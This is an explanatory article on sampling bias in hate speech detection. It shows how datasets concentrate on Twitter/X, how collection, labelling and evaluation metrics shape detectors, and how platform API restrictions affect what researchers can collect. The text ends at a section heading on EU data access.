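# Sampling bias in hate speech research: why studies concentrate on a few platforms and how this skews detection

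## How a hate speech detector is built and where the choice of platform enters

Hate speech is expression that attacks or demeans people because of a group identity such as religion, ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. Social media carry far more posts than people can read, so companies and researchers rely on detectors, also called classifiers, which are programs that label posts, for example as hateful. Companies use them to moderate content and find users who need support, while social scientists use them to measure how much abuse there is and study what drives it. Building or testing a detector requires a dataset, a collection of posts that people have labelled, for example as hateful or not.

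Researchers have taken most of these datasets from a few platforms, above all Twitter (now X). The effect on a detector depends on what happens to a post between the platform and the finished program. The Twitter dataset that Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) built is a good example because they described each step in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. The dataset is old but still used. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) trained a new detector on 36 English datasets, including this one.

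### From a platform to a labelled dataset

In one tweet in the Davidson dataset, a user writes that anyone who is not an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has no right to be alive in the United States, and calls such people filth. The tweet contains no slur, and it was included because of decisions that had little to do with how hateful it was.

The first decision was the platform. The team collected posts through Twitter's API (application programming interface), which lets programs request data from the platform, so comments under YouTube videos could not enter the dataset. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) applies terms from survey research to online data. The target population is the set of posts, users or views that researchers want to draw a conclusion about. The sampling frame is the set of posts they can draw from, and the chosen platform acts as that frame. If the study is about hate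 on Twitter, the frame and the target population largely coincide, but if it is about online hate in general, the frame leaves out most of the target population.

Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, give reasons to think that platforms are not interchangeable, which would make the omission harmful. Twitter capped posts at 140 and later 280 characters, so a detector trained on tweets may perform poorly on longer texts. Users' age, income and education differ between platforms. Norms also differ. Mainstream sites tend to remove overt threats, while Gab and 4chan tolerate them, so the kind of hate speech left for researchers to collect is different.

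To select posts, the team next searched Twitter for words and phrases from Hatebase, an online list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech, and found tweets by 33,458 users. It then downloaded those users' timelines, 85.4 million tweets in all, and drew about 25,000 at random from the tweets that contained a listed term. The random draw therefore covered only tweets with a listed term by people who had used such terms before, rather than Twitter as a whole, and it missed hateful tweets that contained no listed term. The tweet about Protestants was included because something in it matched the list, which also contains words as ordinary as "bird".

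Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the posts collected and the target population, caused by how the posts were collected. Survey methodologists use the term more narrowly, for a draw that gives some members of the frame a lower chance of selection than others. They use "coverage error" for a mismatch between the frame and the target population. The broader sense is more practical for hate speech data, where both problems usually occur together, but the distinction is still useful because even a perfect draw cannot correct coverage error.

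Three or more crowd workers then labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither, and the majority decided the final label. They labelled the tweet about Protestants as hate speech. They gave only about 5% of the tweets that label, although every tweet contained a term from a hate speech list.

Other labellers with other instructions would have drawn the line elsewhere. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) compares the guidelines behind four much-studied Twitter datasets. Waseem and Hovy's 2016 guidelines include a sexist or racial slur among the grounds for marking a tweet as hateful. Davidson's workers were told nearly the opposite, that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. Basile and colleagues' 2019 dataset counts only hate against women or immigrants, so an attack on Protestants or gay men would be labelled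 not hateful. Of the 135 datasets surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025), 23 report no definition, 71 borrow an earlier one and 41 write their own. Even a clear definition does not settle how people apply it. Davidson's workers tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful and sexist ones as merely offensive.

### What the model learns and how researchers score it

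A model then learns from the labels. The Davidson team used logistic regression, which gives each feature of a post a numerical weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. The features included single words, sequences of two or three words, and counts of hashtags, mentions, retweets and links. Training adjusts the weights until the model's labels match the human ones as closely as possible. The choice of platform affects this step too, because retweets are a Twitter convention and the weight on a word depends on how the people in this sample of Twitter used it.

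To score a detector, researchers hold back part of the dataset during training, let the detector label it, and compare the result with the human labels. Davidson and colleagues reported an overall F1 of 0.90, which sounds excellent. For the hateful class alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61. What these figures mean is easiest to see in counts. *HateCheck* (2020), a paper that introduced a set of test sentences for detectors, counted 1,430 hateful tweets among the 24,783 in the public version of the data. Applying the two published rates to those totals, and merging "offensive" and "neither" into "not hateful", gives approximately this:

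| | People: hateful | People: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector: hateful** | 872 (true positives) | 1,110 (false positives) | 1,982 |
| **Detector: not hateful** | 558 (false negatives) | 22,243 (true negatives) | 22,801 |
| **Total** | 1,430 | 23,353 | 24,783 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 872 / 1,982 = 0.44, so more than half of the flags are wrong. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags, here 872 / 1,430 = 0.61. The detector missed the tweet about Protestants, labelling it neither hateful nor offensive, which is a typical error for hateful tweets without slurs or curse words.

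F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class, 2PR / (P + R), and is low if either of them is low. It is 0.51 for the hateful class and 0.96 for the "not hateful" class, where precision is 0.98 and recall is 0.95. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all classes, here (0.51 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.74, so the small class counts as much as the large one. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, can be high even when a detector misses every hateful post. A program that never flagged anything would reach 94.2% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the detector in the table, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.49.

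The published 0.90 cannot be a macro-F1, because with the hateful class at 0.51, the other two original classes would need to average above 1, the highest possible F1. The figure must give more weight to the larger classes, and 77% of the tweets are in the "offensive" class. Comparing detectors therefore requires checking which average each paper reports. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) points out that some papers use the name macro-F1 for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, rather than the average of the per-class F1 scores. On the counts above both formulas give 0.74, but in extreme cases they can differ by as much as 0.5.

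Prevalence, also in the table, is the share of all posts, or of all views, that is hateful. In this dataset it is 1,430 / 24,783, or 5.8%, but that figure results from the word list and does not measure prevalence on Twitter as a whole. Across the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, an average of 36.7% of the content was abusive, against probably less than 1% in ordinary online traffic. Precision falls as hate becomes rarer, so precision measured on these datasets does not apply to ordinary traffic.

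### Fine-tuned and prompted detectors

Unlike Davidson's team, most researchers now start from a language model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on labelled posts. Others take a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, and give it only instructions. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of Urdu comments in Latin script, the prompt instructs the model to answer 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for any other, without explanation. It counts offensive language as toxic, so it merges two classes that Davidson's team deliberately separated. With a prompted model, the definition is in the instructions instead of the labellers' guidelines. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested prompts that add parts to a basic definition, such as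 a list of protected attributes or a clause on implicit hate. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) concludes from work of this kind that the wording can substantially change a model's answers.

A prompted model needs no labelled posts to learn from, so the choice of platform cannot shape it through them. That choice still affects its evaluation, because researchers test prompted and trained models on the same datasets. Edman and colleagues used 17 tasks from nine datasets, at least five of which contain Twitter posts. Their own LLM, fine-tuned on all 36 datasets together, averaged 70.3 on a scale to 100, mostly in macro-F1. The same model averaged 68.0 when fine-tuned separately for each test dataset, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that was only prompted, averaged 55.3. Girón and colleagues found a similar gap between prompting and fine-tuning within a single model, Google's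 Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. On the HateXplain dataset, the model scored 0.61 when prompted directly and 0.92 after fine-tuning on that dataset.

Part of the gap between fine-tuned and prompted models comes from the labels rather than from skill. Fine-tuning also teaches a model which posts one group of labellers counted as hate speech, and the held-back posts are labelled by the same standard. A prompted model that applies a different but reasonable definition loses points.

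### Why a score from the same collection misses a shared bias

Scoring a detector on held-back posts assumes, as Yin and Zubiaga point out, that the training posts, the test posts and the posts it will later classify all come from the same distribution. A random split guarantees that the training and test posts do, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it for later posts. If a collection contains no long posts, or no hate speech without a listed word, the test set has none either, so the detector is never tested on the cases where it would fail.

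A small calculation makes the point exact. Let *w* be the share of the target population's hateful posts that is on a given platform, and *R* the detector's recall there. Recall over the whole target population is then the weighted sum

*R*(target) = *w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of hateful posts are on Twitter and three quarters are on YouTube, and that a detector trained on tweets finds 80% of those on Twitter and 50% of those on YouTube. Its recall across both platforms is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.50, or about 0.58. A test on held-back tweets would measure only its recall on Twitter, which is 0.80. Testing on more tweets would make that estimate more precise but would not correct for the missing YouTube posts.

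If recall were the same on every platform, the weights in the formula would not matter, and a Twitter-only dataset would not harm this measure. An uneven choice of platforms in a dataset therefore does not prove that it has harmed the detector. Only a test on posts from other platforms can show whether it has.

A peculiarity shared by the training and test data can inflate a detector's score, and it can come from individual users as well as from the platform. Yin and Zubiaga report that two users wrote 65% of the hateful tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, and that tweets by both appear in the training and test sets. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the style of those two users. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that scores on popular datasets fall considerably under more realistic conditions that reduce such biases.

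### Platform, selection and labelling are separate questions

Any two datasets can therefore differ in which platform the researchers sampled, which posts they took from it, and how people labelled those posts. Discussions of "dataset bias" often don't separate these differences, and neither do many experiments. Suppose a detector trained on Davidson's tweets does badly on a set of Facebook comments. The change of platform may be one cause, but the Facebook team probably also used different search words, or none, and gave its labellers a different definition of hate speech, so the drop in score combines the effects of all three differences.

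The causes need different remedies. More keywords will not bring in YouTube comments, adding YouTube comments will not help if labellers on the two platforms mean different things by "hateful", and new labelling guidelines cannot recover posts that nobody collected. The causes can also interact. *Confronting Abusive Language Online (2020)*, a survey of the field, describes how source platform and sampling method together determine whether a dataset contains mostly explicit abuse or subtler forms such as stereotypes.

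Detectors can perform much worse on a new dataset even when it comes from the same platform. In 2018 experiments that Yin and Zubiaga review, Gröndahl and colleagues trained detectors on one Twitter hate speech dataset and tested them on another, also from Twitter. Macro-F1 fell by more than 30 points.

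## Measuring how far datasets over-represent a platform

Anyone can use published counts to measure how far datasets over-represent a platform, even without knowing how much this harms detectors. This means comparing the platform's share of the datasets with its share of whatever the datasets should represent, such as people's use of social media.

### Counting datasets by platform

A single paper may release tweets in three languages, or posts from both Twitter and Facebook, so a reviewer first has to decide what counts as one dataset. Vidgen and Derczynski split a paper's data wherever the language or platform differed. Wang and colleagues split it only where the parts differed substantially. They count ETHOS as one dataset, for example, because it draws on two sources but is otherwise built uniformly. Since such a dataset is counted under each of its sources, their counts by source add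 up to more than 135, the total number of datasets.

The scope of the search matters as much. Both of these teams accepted abusive and offensive language in general. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers only hate speech, in eight languages, and includes the 75 of 143 candidate datasets that were documented and obtainable. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues, 2025) covers English datasets suited to giving one post several labels, such as the type of hate and the group attacked. *HATEPRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 dataset papers chosen partly by citation count. *Social media platforms and the spreading of hate speech* (Clausen, Frischlich and Mayer, 2026) counts studies instead of datasets, and only studies of hate against sexual and gender minorities.

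| Review | Scope | Total | Using Twitter/X | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and Derczynski | Public abusive language datasets, any language, 2016–2020 | 63 datasets | 39 (62%) | Facebook 6, Wikipedia 3 |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Hate speech datasets in eight languages | 75 datasets | 48 (64%) | Other sources only 16, synthetic 11 |
| Wang and colleagues | Hateful, abusive or offensive language, 36 languages, search in early 2025 | 135 datasets | 70 (52%) | Facebook 15, news comments 13, YouTube 11, Reddit 10, Gab 4, Instagram 2 |
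| Bäumler and colleagues | English multi-label datasets, 2016–2023 | 28 datasets | 12 or 13 (43–46%) | YouTube 4, Facebook 1, Reddit 1, and others |
| Rizwan and colleagues | Dataset papers in 20 languages, chosen partly by citations | 38 papers | Over 50% | YouTube, Instagram, Reddit and WhatsApp under 10% each |
| Clausen and colleagues | Studies of hate against sexual and gender minorities, published in English | 145 studies | 72 (50%) | YouTube 53 (37%), Facebook 19 (13%), Instagram 10 (7%) |

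Twitter is the largest source in all six counts. YouTube comes closest to Twitter in Clausen and colleagues' count of studies, partly because of reuse. The figure is "12 or 13" because Bäumler and colleagues give 12 in their text but list Twitter as a source for 13 datasets, two of which also contain posts from Facebook or Gab.

Synthetic datasets consist of posts that people or programs wrote specifically for them. Because these posts don't come from a platform, it makes sense to exclude them when measuring where researchers collect data. Excluding the 11 synthetic datasets from the survey by Tonneau and colleagues leaves 64 datasets and raises Twitter's share from 64% to 75%.

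The same survey shows that the concentration on Twitter is weaker in English than in other languages. Tweets appear in 15 of the 29 English datasets, compared with 33 of the 46 datasets in the other seven languages combined. Ten of the 16 datasets that use neither Twitter nor synthetic posts are in English. Every non-synthetic Arabic dataset comes from Twitter alone, so someone building an Arabic detector may find no public data from a second platform to test it on.

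### What the counts can show about a trend

Twitter's share was 62% in the 2020 review and 52% in the 2025 one, which looks like a decline. These two reviews are the most comparable of the six because Wang and colleagues started from the online catalogue that Vidgen and Derczynski had set up. This also means that most of the 63 datasets in the older review are probably among the 135 in the newer one. If all of them were, and both teams had counted in the same way, 31 of the 72 additional datasets, or 43%, would be from Twitter. The fall among newer datasets would then be steeper than the drop from 62% to 52%.

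But the teams counted datasets differently. Vidgen and Derczynski required public data and a paper at a recognised venue. Wang and colleagues also changed method partway through their period. The catalogue has few entries after 2023, so for those years they relied on Google Scholar searches and read only the first three pages of results. A shift in the mix of platforms after 2023 could therefore come from the change in search method.

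Two surveys that drew on the same catalogue disagree about whether English has become less dominant. Tonneau and colleagues found that the share of their datasets in English fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. Wang and colleagues, who covered more languages and a broader range of abuse, found no decline in the dominance of English and suggested that search scope and methods might explain the disagreement. A ten-point difference between two other reviews is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

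The absolute numbers support a more modest conclusion, that researchers have very probably begun to draw more on other platforms while Twitter has remained the largest source by far. Vidgen and Derczynski found YouTube and Reddit in one dataset each, and five years later Wang and colleagues found YouTube in 11 and Reddit in 10. Stricter rules on public access may have kept a few early datasets out of the first review, but they are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

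Publication also lags behind collection. Bäumler and colleagues mention a dataset published in 2021 that contains YouTube comments from 2008 and earlier. Datasets of old tweets can keep appearing for years after X ended free access to its API in 2023. A proper test for a trend would apply the same inclusion rule to every year and sort the datasets by collection date.

### Setting the counts against use

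The fullest figures on use come from the United States. For *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026), the polling organisation Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 adults between January and June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. It found that 84% of US adults ever use YouTube, 70% Facebook, 51% Instagram, 37% TikTok, 25% Reddit and 18% X. Gottfried and Park's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) reported 21% for X in the previous year's survey. TikTok has twice as many adult users in the country as X, yet Clausen and colleagues found it in fewer than 5% of studies.

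The representation ratio turns this comparison into one number per platform. It is the platform's share of datasets divided by its share of use:

ratio = (*D* / total *D*) / (*U* / total *U*)

Here *D* is the number of datasets that use the platform, *U* is the percentage of people who use it, and the totals cover all the platforms in the comparison. A ratio above 1 means the platform is over-represented. The total for *U* exceeds 100 because most people use several platforms. In 2025 the percentages for X, Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Instagram added up to 252, so the average US adult used about two and a half of the five.

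X accounts for 65% of dataset uses across these five platforms (70 of 108, by Wang and colleagues' counts) but only 8% of the points of use (21 of 252). The first share is 7.8 times the second.

| Platform | Datasets | Share of datasets | Use, 2025 | Share of use, 2025 | Ratio, 2025 | Use, 2026 | Ratio, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 64.8% | 21% | 8.3% | **7.8** | 18% | **8.9** |
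| Reddit | 10 | 9.3% | 26% | 10.3% | **0.9** | 25% | **0.9** |
| Facebook | 15 | 13.9% | 71% | 28.2% | **0.5** | 70% | **0.5** |
| YouTube | 11 | 10.2% | 84% | 33.3% | **0.3** | 84% | **0.3** |
| Instagram | 2 | 1.9% | 50% | 19.8% | **0.1** | 51% | **0.1** |
| Total | 108 | 100% | 252 | 100% | | 248 | |

The ratio for X rose from 7.8 to 8.9 between the two years, although the dataset counts are the same in both columns. Nearly all of the rise comes from the drop in use from 21% to 18%. The survey's margin of error alone makes the 2026 ratio uncertain. It would be 9.9 if true use were 16.2%, and 8.2 if it were 19.8%. The data are therefore only precise enough to put the ratio at eight or nine.

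### How the choice of yardstick changes the ratio

Every ratio in the table depends on which platforms are listed, because each platform is measured against the whole list. In 2025, X's ratio could not have exceeded 12 (252 / 21), even if every dataset had come from X. Reddit's ratio of 0.9 is close to proportionate only because X makes up so much of the total. Without X, Reddit has 10 of the remaining 38 dataset uses and 26 of the remaining 231 points of use, and its ratio rises to 2.3.

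Comparing two platforms directly avoids this, because adding or removing other platforms does not change the result. The number of datasets per point of use is 70 / 21 for X and 15 / 71 for Facebook, so X has about 16 times as many datasets as Facebook relative to its use. By the same calculation, Reddit has nearly twice as many as Facebook.

Researchers built many of these datasets well before 2025, so later usage figures may not be a fair comparison. Pew's 2019 figures were 73% for YouTube, 69% for Facebook, 37% for Instagram, 22% for Twitter and 11% for Reddit. Using these figures, the ratio is 6.2 for Twitter and 1.8 for Reddit, which was much smaller then. Twitter never rose above 24% in the series, so its later decline does not fully explain its over-representation.

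Twitter's high ratio does not seem to result from comparing datasets in 36 languages with platform use among adults in the United States. Among the English datasets in the list that Bäumler and colleagues compiled, 13 use Twitter, four YouTube, one Facebook, one Reddit and none Instagram. When only these are counted, Twitter's ratio against the 2025 survey is 8.2, close to the 7.8 for all languages. However, the counts are small, and many people who write English online live outside the United States.

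Worldwide user numbers make the imbalance look larger. Rizwan and colleagues cite 3 billion users for Facebook and 611 million for X. On those figures, X has about 23 times as many datasets per user as Facebook, compared with 16 times on the US survey. For a dataset in a European language, the user counts published under the Digital Services Act are a better source. The act requires online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, to publish their monthly active users in the EU. These counts can include people who view content without an account, so they should not be mixed with survey percentages in one calculation.

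Tonneau and colleagues studied which countries the tweet authors in hate speech datasets came from, but their choice of baselines is also a useful model for measuring platform bias. They compared these tweet authors with three populations: people who tweeted on one day in September 2022, the audience that Facebook's advertising tool reports for Facebook and Instagram, and all speakers of the language. A dataset can resemble the first population and still differ greatly from the third. The right baseline depends on whether the study is about Twitter, social media or a whole language community.

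### Users, views and hateful posts

All the usage figures so far count people, so someone who opens an app once a month counts as much as someone who spends hours on it every day. The platforms rank differently by daily use. MarketingProfs' *Social Media Platform Trends in the US*, a summary of the 2025 survey, reports that 52% of adults use Facebook daily and 48% use YouTube daily, although more adults use YouTube at least sometimes.

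Most people go to YouTube to watch videos, but almost all of the 53 YouTube studies that Clausen and colleagues found analysed only the written comments. Pew's 84% includes people who never scroll down to the comments and so see none of the text these studies collect. The ratio of 0.3 therefore probably exaggerates how far datasets neglect YouTube comments, and it does not measure how far they neglect the videos. A study of what people are exposed to would need views of posts and comments as its denominator.

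For a detector's recall, the relevant denominator is the number of hateful posts, because these posts set the weights *w* in the earlier recall formula. A platform's share of them depends on the product of its number of users, the average number of posts per user, and the proportion of posts that are hateful. Usage surveys provide only the number of users.

We can still calculate how different the other two would have to be for the current mix of datasets to be proportionate. X has 70 dataset uses against 38 for the other four platforms, so it would need to have 70 / 38, or 1.84, times as many hateful posts as the other four together. In 2025 it had 21 points of use against their 231, so the average X user would have to write 1.84 × 231 / 21, or about 20, times as many hateful posts as the average user of the other platforms. With the 2026 figures, the factor is about 24. Some excess is plausible,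 because X is built around short public posts and YouTube around video, but a factor of 20 is a lot to assume without evidence.

The opposite case is a small platform with a lot of hate. Gab has four datasets in the count by Wang and colleagues. If 1% of US adults used Gab (an invented figure) and we added it to the five platforms in the table, its ratio would be about 9, higher than X's in 2025. But a researcher who needs examples of the overt threats that Gab tolerates has a good reason to collect more from it than its number of users alone would justify.

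### Datasets, papers and posts

Counting datasets gives one used by hundreds of teams the same weight as one that nobody has used. Vidgen and Derczynski noted that three datasets dominated the field: the Davidson dataset, the Waseem and Hovy dataset, and a collection of personal attacks in discussions among Wikipedia editors. Two of the three come from Twitter. They also report that 800 teams downloaded the training data for a 2019 competition on detecting online abuse, and that 115 submitted a system. That dataset, also made up of tweets, would count only once in a tally of datasets, even though dozens of papers could have used it.

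Reuse can favour other platforms too. Wikipedia supplied only three of the 63 datasets in that review, all from one publication, but one of them was among the three datasets that dominated the field.

YouTube may be another example. It appears in 37% of the studies that Clausen and colleagues reviewed, but in only 8% of the datasets that Wang and colleagues found. Clausen and colleagues give no separate figure for Reddit, so a fair comparison of the two counts has to leave it out. When calculated from the other four platforms and the 2025 survey, YouTube's ratio is 0.3 for datasets and 0.9 for studies, and X's is 7.7 for datasets and 5.0 for studies.

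Clausen and colleagues warn that reuse may skew their platform figures, because participants in a competition often analyse the same dataset and then publish separate papers. The mix of languages also suggests reuse. Tamil, one of the languages where they say particular datasets drive the research, appears in 35 of their 145 publications, almost as many as Spanish with 37. Their 53 YouTube studies therefore represent fewer than 53 separate collections of comments. It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from reuse, since their review also covers a narrower subject. The selection by Rizwan and colleagues falls between the two kinds of count because it lists dataset papers but favours those that others cite often.

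Counting posts instead of datasets makes Twitter's share much smaller. Twitter supplies nearly half of the 28 datasets that Bäumler and colleagues list, but only roughly 200,000 of the more than 2.5 million English posts in them, or under 8%. This is because a single dataset contains about 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting system for news sites. Vidgen and Derczynski, whose datasets ranged from 469 posts to 17 million, decided against weighting by size because larger datasets are often less carefully made. That is sensible for describing a field, but the number of posts matters to anyone who trains on several datasets at once. A detector trained on all the posts in those 28 datasets would learn mostly from news comments. Using an equal number of posts from each dataset would add far more tweets to the mix.

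One formula covers all three ways of counting. Let *s* be the fraction of a dataset's posts that come from the platform in question, and *n* the weight given to that dataset. The platform's share of the whole collection is then

share = (*n*₁*s*₁ + *n*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …)

Setting every *n* to 1 counts each dataset equally. Setting it to the number of papers that use each dataset shows what researchers work on, and setting it to the number of posts from each dataset that a model will see in training, after any trimming of the larger datasets, shows what that model learns from. The fractions also account for datasets that draw on more than one platform. HateXplain, for example, contains 9,055 tweets and 11,093 Gab posts, so it counts as 0.45 of a dataset for Twitter and 0.55 for Gab. The reviews' method would count it as a whole dataset for each platform.

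## Why researchers collect from the platforms that are easiest to reach

Reviewers of the field mostly attribute Twitter's large share of the datasets to ease of access. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025) reviewed 140 publications in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* and concluded that researchers relied on Twitter mainly because its data were easy to get. Clausen and colleagues point to its free, open API. Neither team tested the explanation, for instance by asking researchers why they had chosen a platform. It fits the history of access, but the free API was only part of what made Twitter easy to use.

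### What made Twitter convenient

From about 2010, many platforms voluntarily opened APIs, beginning what *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) calls a "golden age" of data access. *The Data Transparency Crisis*, by NetLab, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, explains that the companies benefited too, because outside developers used the APIs to build new services at little cost to the platforms. Twitter was especially generous. According to *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), researchers could retrieve up to 10 million tweets a month for free, including old ones, and hate speech detection became one of the four main uses of the data.

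YouTube has also long had a free API, yet it supplies far fewer datasets, partly because of what researchers can search. On Twitter, one query could return posts containing a listed word from anywhere on the platform. YouTube's API searches for videos, so a researcher has to choose videos first and then download the comments under each. This makes hate harder to collect because it is rare. If 1% of comments are abusive, 10,000 comments under arbitrarily chosen videos will contain about 100 abusive ones, and people have to read all 10,000 to find them. A word search avoids most of that reading but misses hate that uses other words.

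Most tweets are also public. Anyone can read a user's tweets unless the user protects the account, so a researcher could collect them without joining a group or asking for permission. On Facebook, people often write only for friends and relatives.

Tweets are also quick to label. A tweet of 140 characters has about 25 words, which take about six seconds to read at 250 words a minute. At that speed, if three people read each of 25,000 tweets, as in the Davidson dataset, they would need about 125 hours in total. Watching the same number of ten-minute videos would take them 12,500 hours. Videos and memes are also harder to judge, because labellers have to interpret the words, images and sound both separately and together. Clausen and colleagues suggest this is one reason why 96% of the studies they reviewed analysed text, 8% images and only 2% video or audio.

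### Closed groups and encrypted messages

University ethics boards commonly ask whether people could expect strangers to read and analyse what they wrote. A study of public tweets usually gets approved more easily than one of a closed Facebook group, where the researcher has to join, decide whether to announce the study, and perhaps obtain members' consent. Announcing the study may change what members write or get the researcher expelled, but hiding it is hard to justify to the board. Consent is even harder to obtain in hate speech research because the members whose posts are most relevant are probably the least willing to give it.

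Researchers can sometimes collect data from sensitive groups. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a German site on constitutional law, gives the example of researchers studying healthcare fraud, who might collect posts from a Facebook group for cancer patients but discard the identifying information. Such safeguards take time to design and defend, though, and a team with a deadline can avoid most of that work by using tweets.

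WhatsApp cannot supply message text through an API because end-to-end encryption allows only the sender and recipients to read it. Researchers can read a group's messages only by joining the group or getting them from a member. WhatsApp also has public channels that anyone can follow, but NetLab UFRJ found that Meta's research tools do not cover them either.

### How the platforms restricted access

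Facebook restricted researchers' access five years before Twitter did. In 2018 journalists revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users through an app that used Facebook's API, and Facebook then closed much of the API to researchers. Collecting from Facebook was therefore already hard while the number of hate speech datasets was growing quickly.

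Twitter ended free access in 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) puts the new price of 1 million tweets a month at $5,000. In 2026, X replaced its $200 and $5,000 monthly plans with payment per use (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). NetLab UFRJ estimated that, under the new pricing, the roughly 14.5 million tweets used in a well-known 2018 study of true and false news would cost $72,500, or half a cent each.

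At $0.005 per post, the 85.4 million tweets that Davidson's team downloaded would cost $427,000. Collecting them would take more than two years, because X limits pay-per-use customers to 3 million posts a month, according to its documentation (NetLab UFRJ gives a cap of 2 million). Under the old free allowance of 10 million a month, the same download would have taken nine months. Searching directly for the listed words and stopping at 25,000 tweets would cost about $125. Charging per post therefore favours keyword sampling, which means collecting posts that contain chosen words or hashtags, over broader methods that gather many posts and discard most of them.

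In 2023 Reddit also cut off Pushshift, an archive from which researchers had downloaded Reddit posts in bulk, and began charging heavy users of its API. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool academics and journalists had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to researchers Meta has approved.

The companies have given several reasons for these limits. Musk said in 2023 that bot operators were abusing Twitter's free API. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company could no longer subsidise businesses that used its data on a large scale. Both companies also object to AI developers training models on their users' posts without paying. NetLab UFRJ, which criticises the restrictions, accepts that AI companies can exploit the same channels researchers use.

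In Europe, the main reason platforms give for restricting researchers' access to data is privacy. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports a talk in which Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS said that platforms had called their data highly sensitive and warned that researchers would handle them carelessly, while selling the same data to paying customers. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, make the same point about X, where anyone could buy equivalent access for $5,000 a month. This is a strong reply to privacy objections about who may see public posts. However, hate speech datasets often contain posts that reveal someone's religion or sexual orientation, and the reply does not settle how researchers should store them.

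### What researchers can request in late 2026

NetLab UFRJ's *Social Media Data Transparency Index*, produced with a team at the University of Cambridge, assesses data access on 15 platforms in the EU, the UK and Brazil. Only YouTube and Bluesky reached the top band for access to users' posts. Democracy Reporting International's *Overview of Platform Data Access Mechanisms (2025)* compares the platforms' application rules and contracts. The table combines both reports' findings with those of Bekavac and Palmieri and with X's 2026 prices. Much of the testing dates from 2025, and platforms often change their terms, so anyone planning a study should check the current terms.

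| Platform | What researchers can request | Who can request it | Cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Public posts | Anyone who pays; researchers studying risks in the EU can apply for free access | About $0.005 per post, or $42,500 a month for the enterprise plan | Monthly cap on pay-per-use; free applications have taken over eight months |
| Reddit | Public posts and comments | Approved researchers | Free for non-commercial research | Limits on volume and data quality |
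| YouTube | Public video details and comments | Anyone with an account | Free | Strict quotas; no search across all comments |
| Facebook and Instagram | Public posts, for some accounts only above a follower threshold | Researchers approved by Meta | No charge per post | API results stay in a controlled environment; 1,000 queries a week |
| TikTok | Public videos' data and comments | Academics in the US and Europe; European civil society groups get a more restricted tool | Free | Approval; data refresh every 30 days; review before publication |
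| Telegram | Messages in public channels and groups | Anyone with an account | Free | No search across the platform, so researchers must already know the channels |
| WhatsApp | Nothing | No one | – | Encrypted messages; no research access to public channels |
| Bluesky | Public posts | Anyone with an account | Free | Rate limits; sparse documentation |

Meta's rules are a particular problem for anyone building a labelled dataset. Researchers can analyse posts inside Meta's controlled environment, but they can export only aggregated results from the API, so they cannot send the posts to outside labellers or publish them as training data. The Content Library's web interface exports some individual posts, but its coverage is limited. These tools may be enough for a sociologist counting posts about migrants, but probably not for a team that needs 25,000 labelled comments.

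TikTok's 30-day rule requires researchers to refresh their data regularly, so they cannot keep a fixed collection that other teams could use for years to compare detectors. Democracy Reporting International found that Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X can all require researchers to delete data, in X's case within 24 hours of a written request.

Even approved researchers do not see everything that users do. Bekavac and Palmieri set up test accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded every post that Instagram and TikTok recommended, and then requested the same posts through the research tools. Instagram's follower threshold alone excluded 49.35% of the posts. New posts could take up to four days to reach the tools, so Stories and live streams, which vanish after 24 hours, never appeared. The same delay would exclude a hateful post that moderators removed on its first day. A Facebook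 or Instagram dataset built with official tools would therefore reduce the dependence on Twitter but would be biased towards larger accounts and posts that survived moderation.

Where researchers work also affects what they can study. TikTok's research API is open to academics in Europe and the United States but not in Brazil. NetLab UFRJ found that Brazil had the worst overall access of the three regions, although access to users' posts differed little between them. Twitter, now X, used to offer researchers everywhere similar terms, which may help explain why research on languages other than English concentrates on it more heavily.

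### The right of access in the European Union

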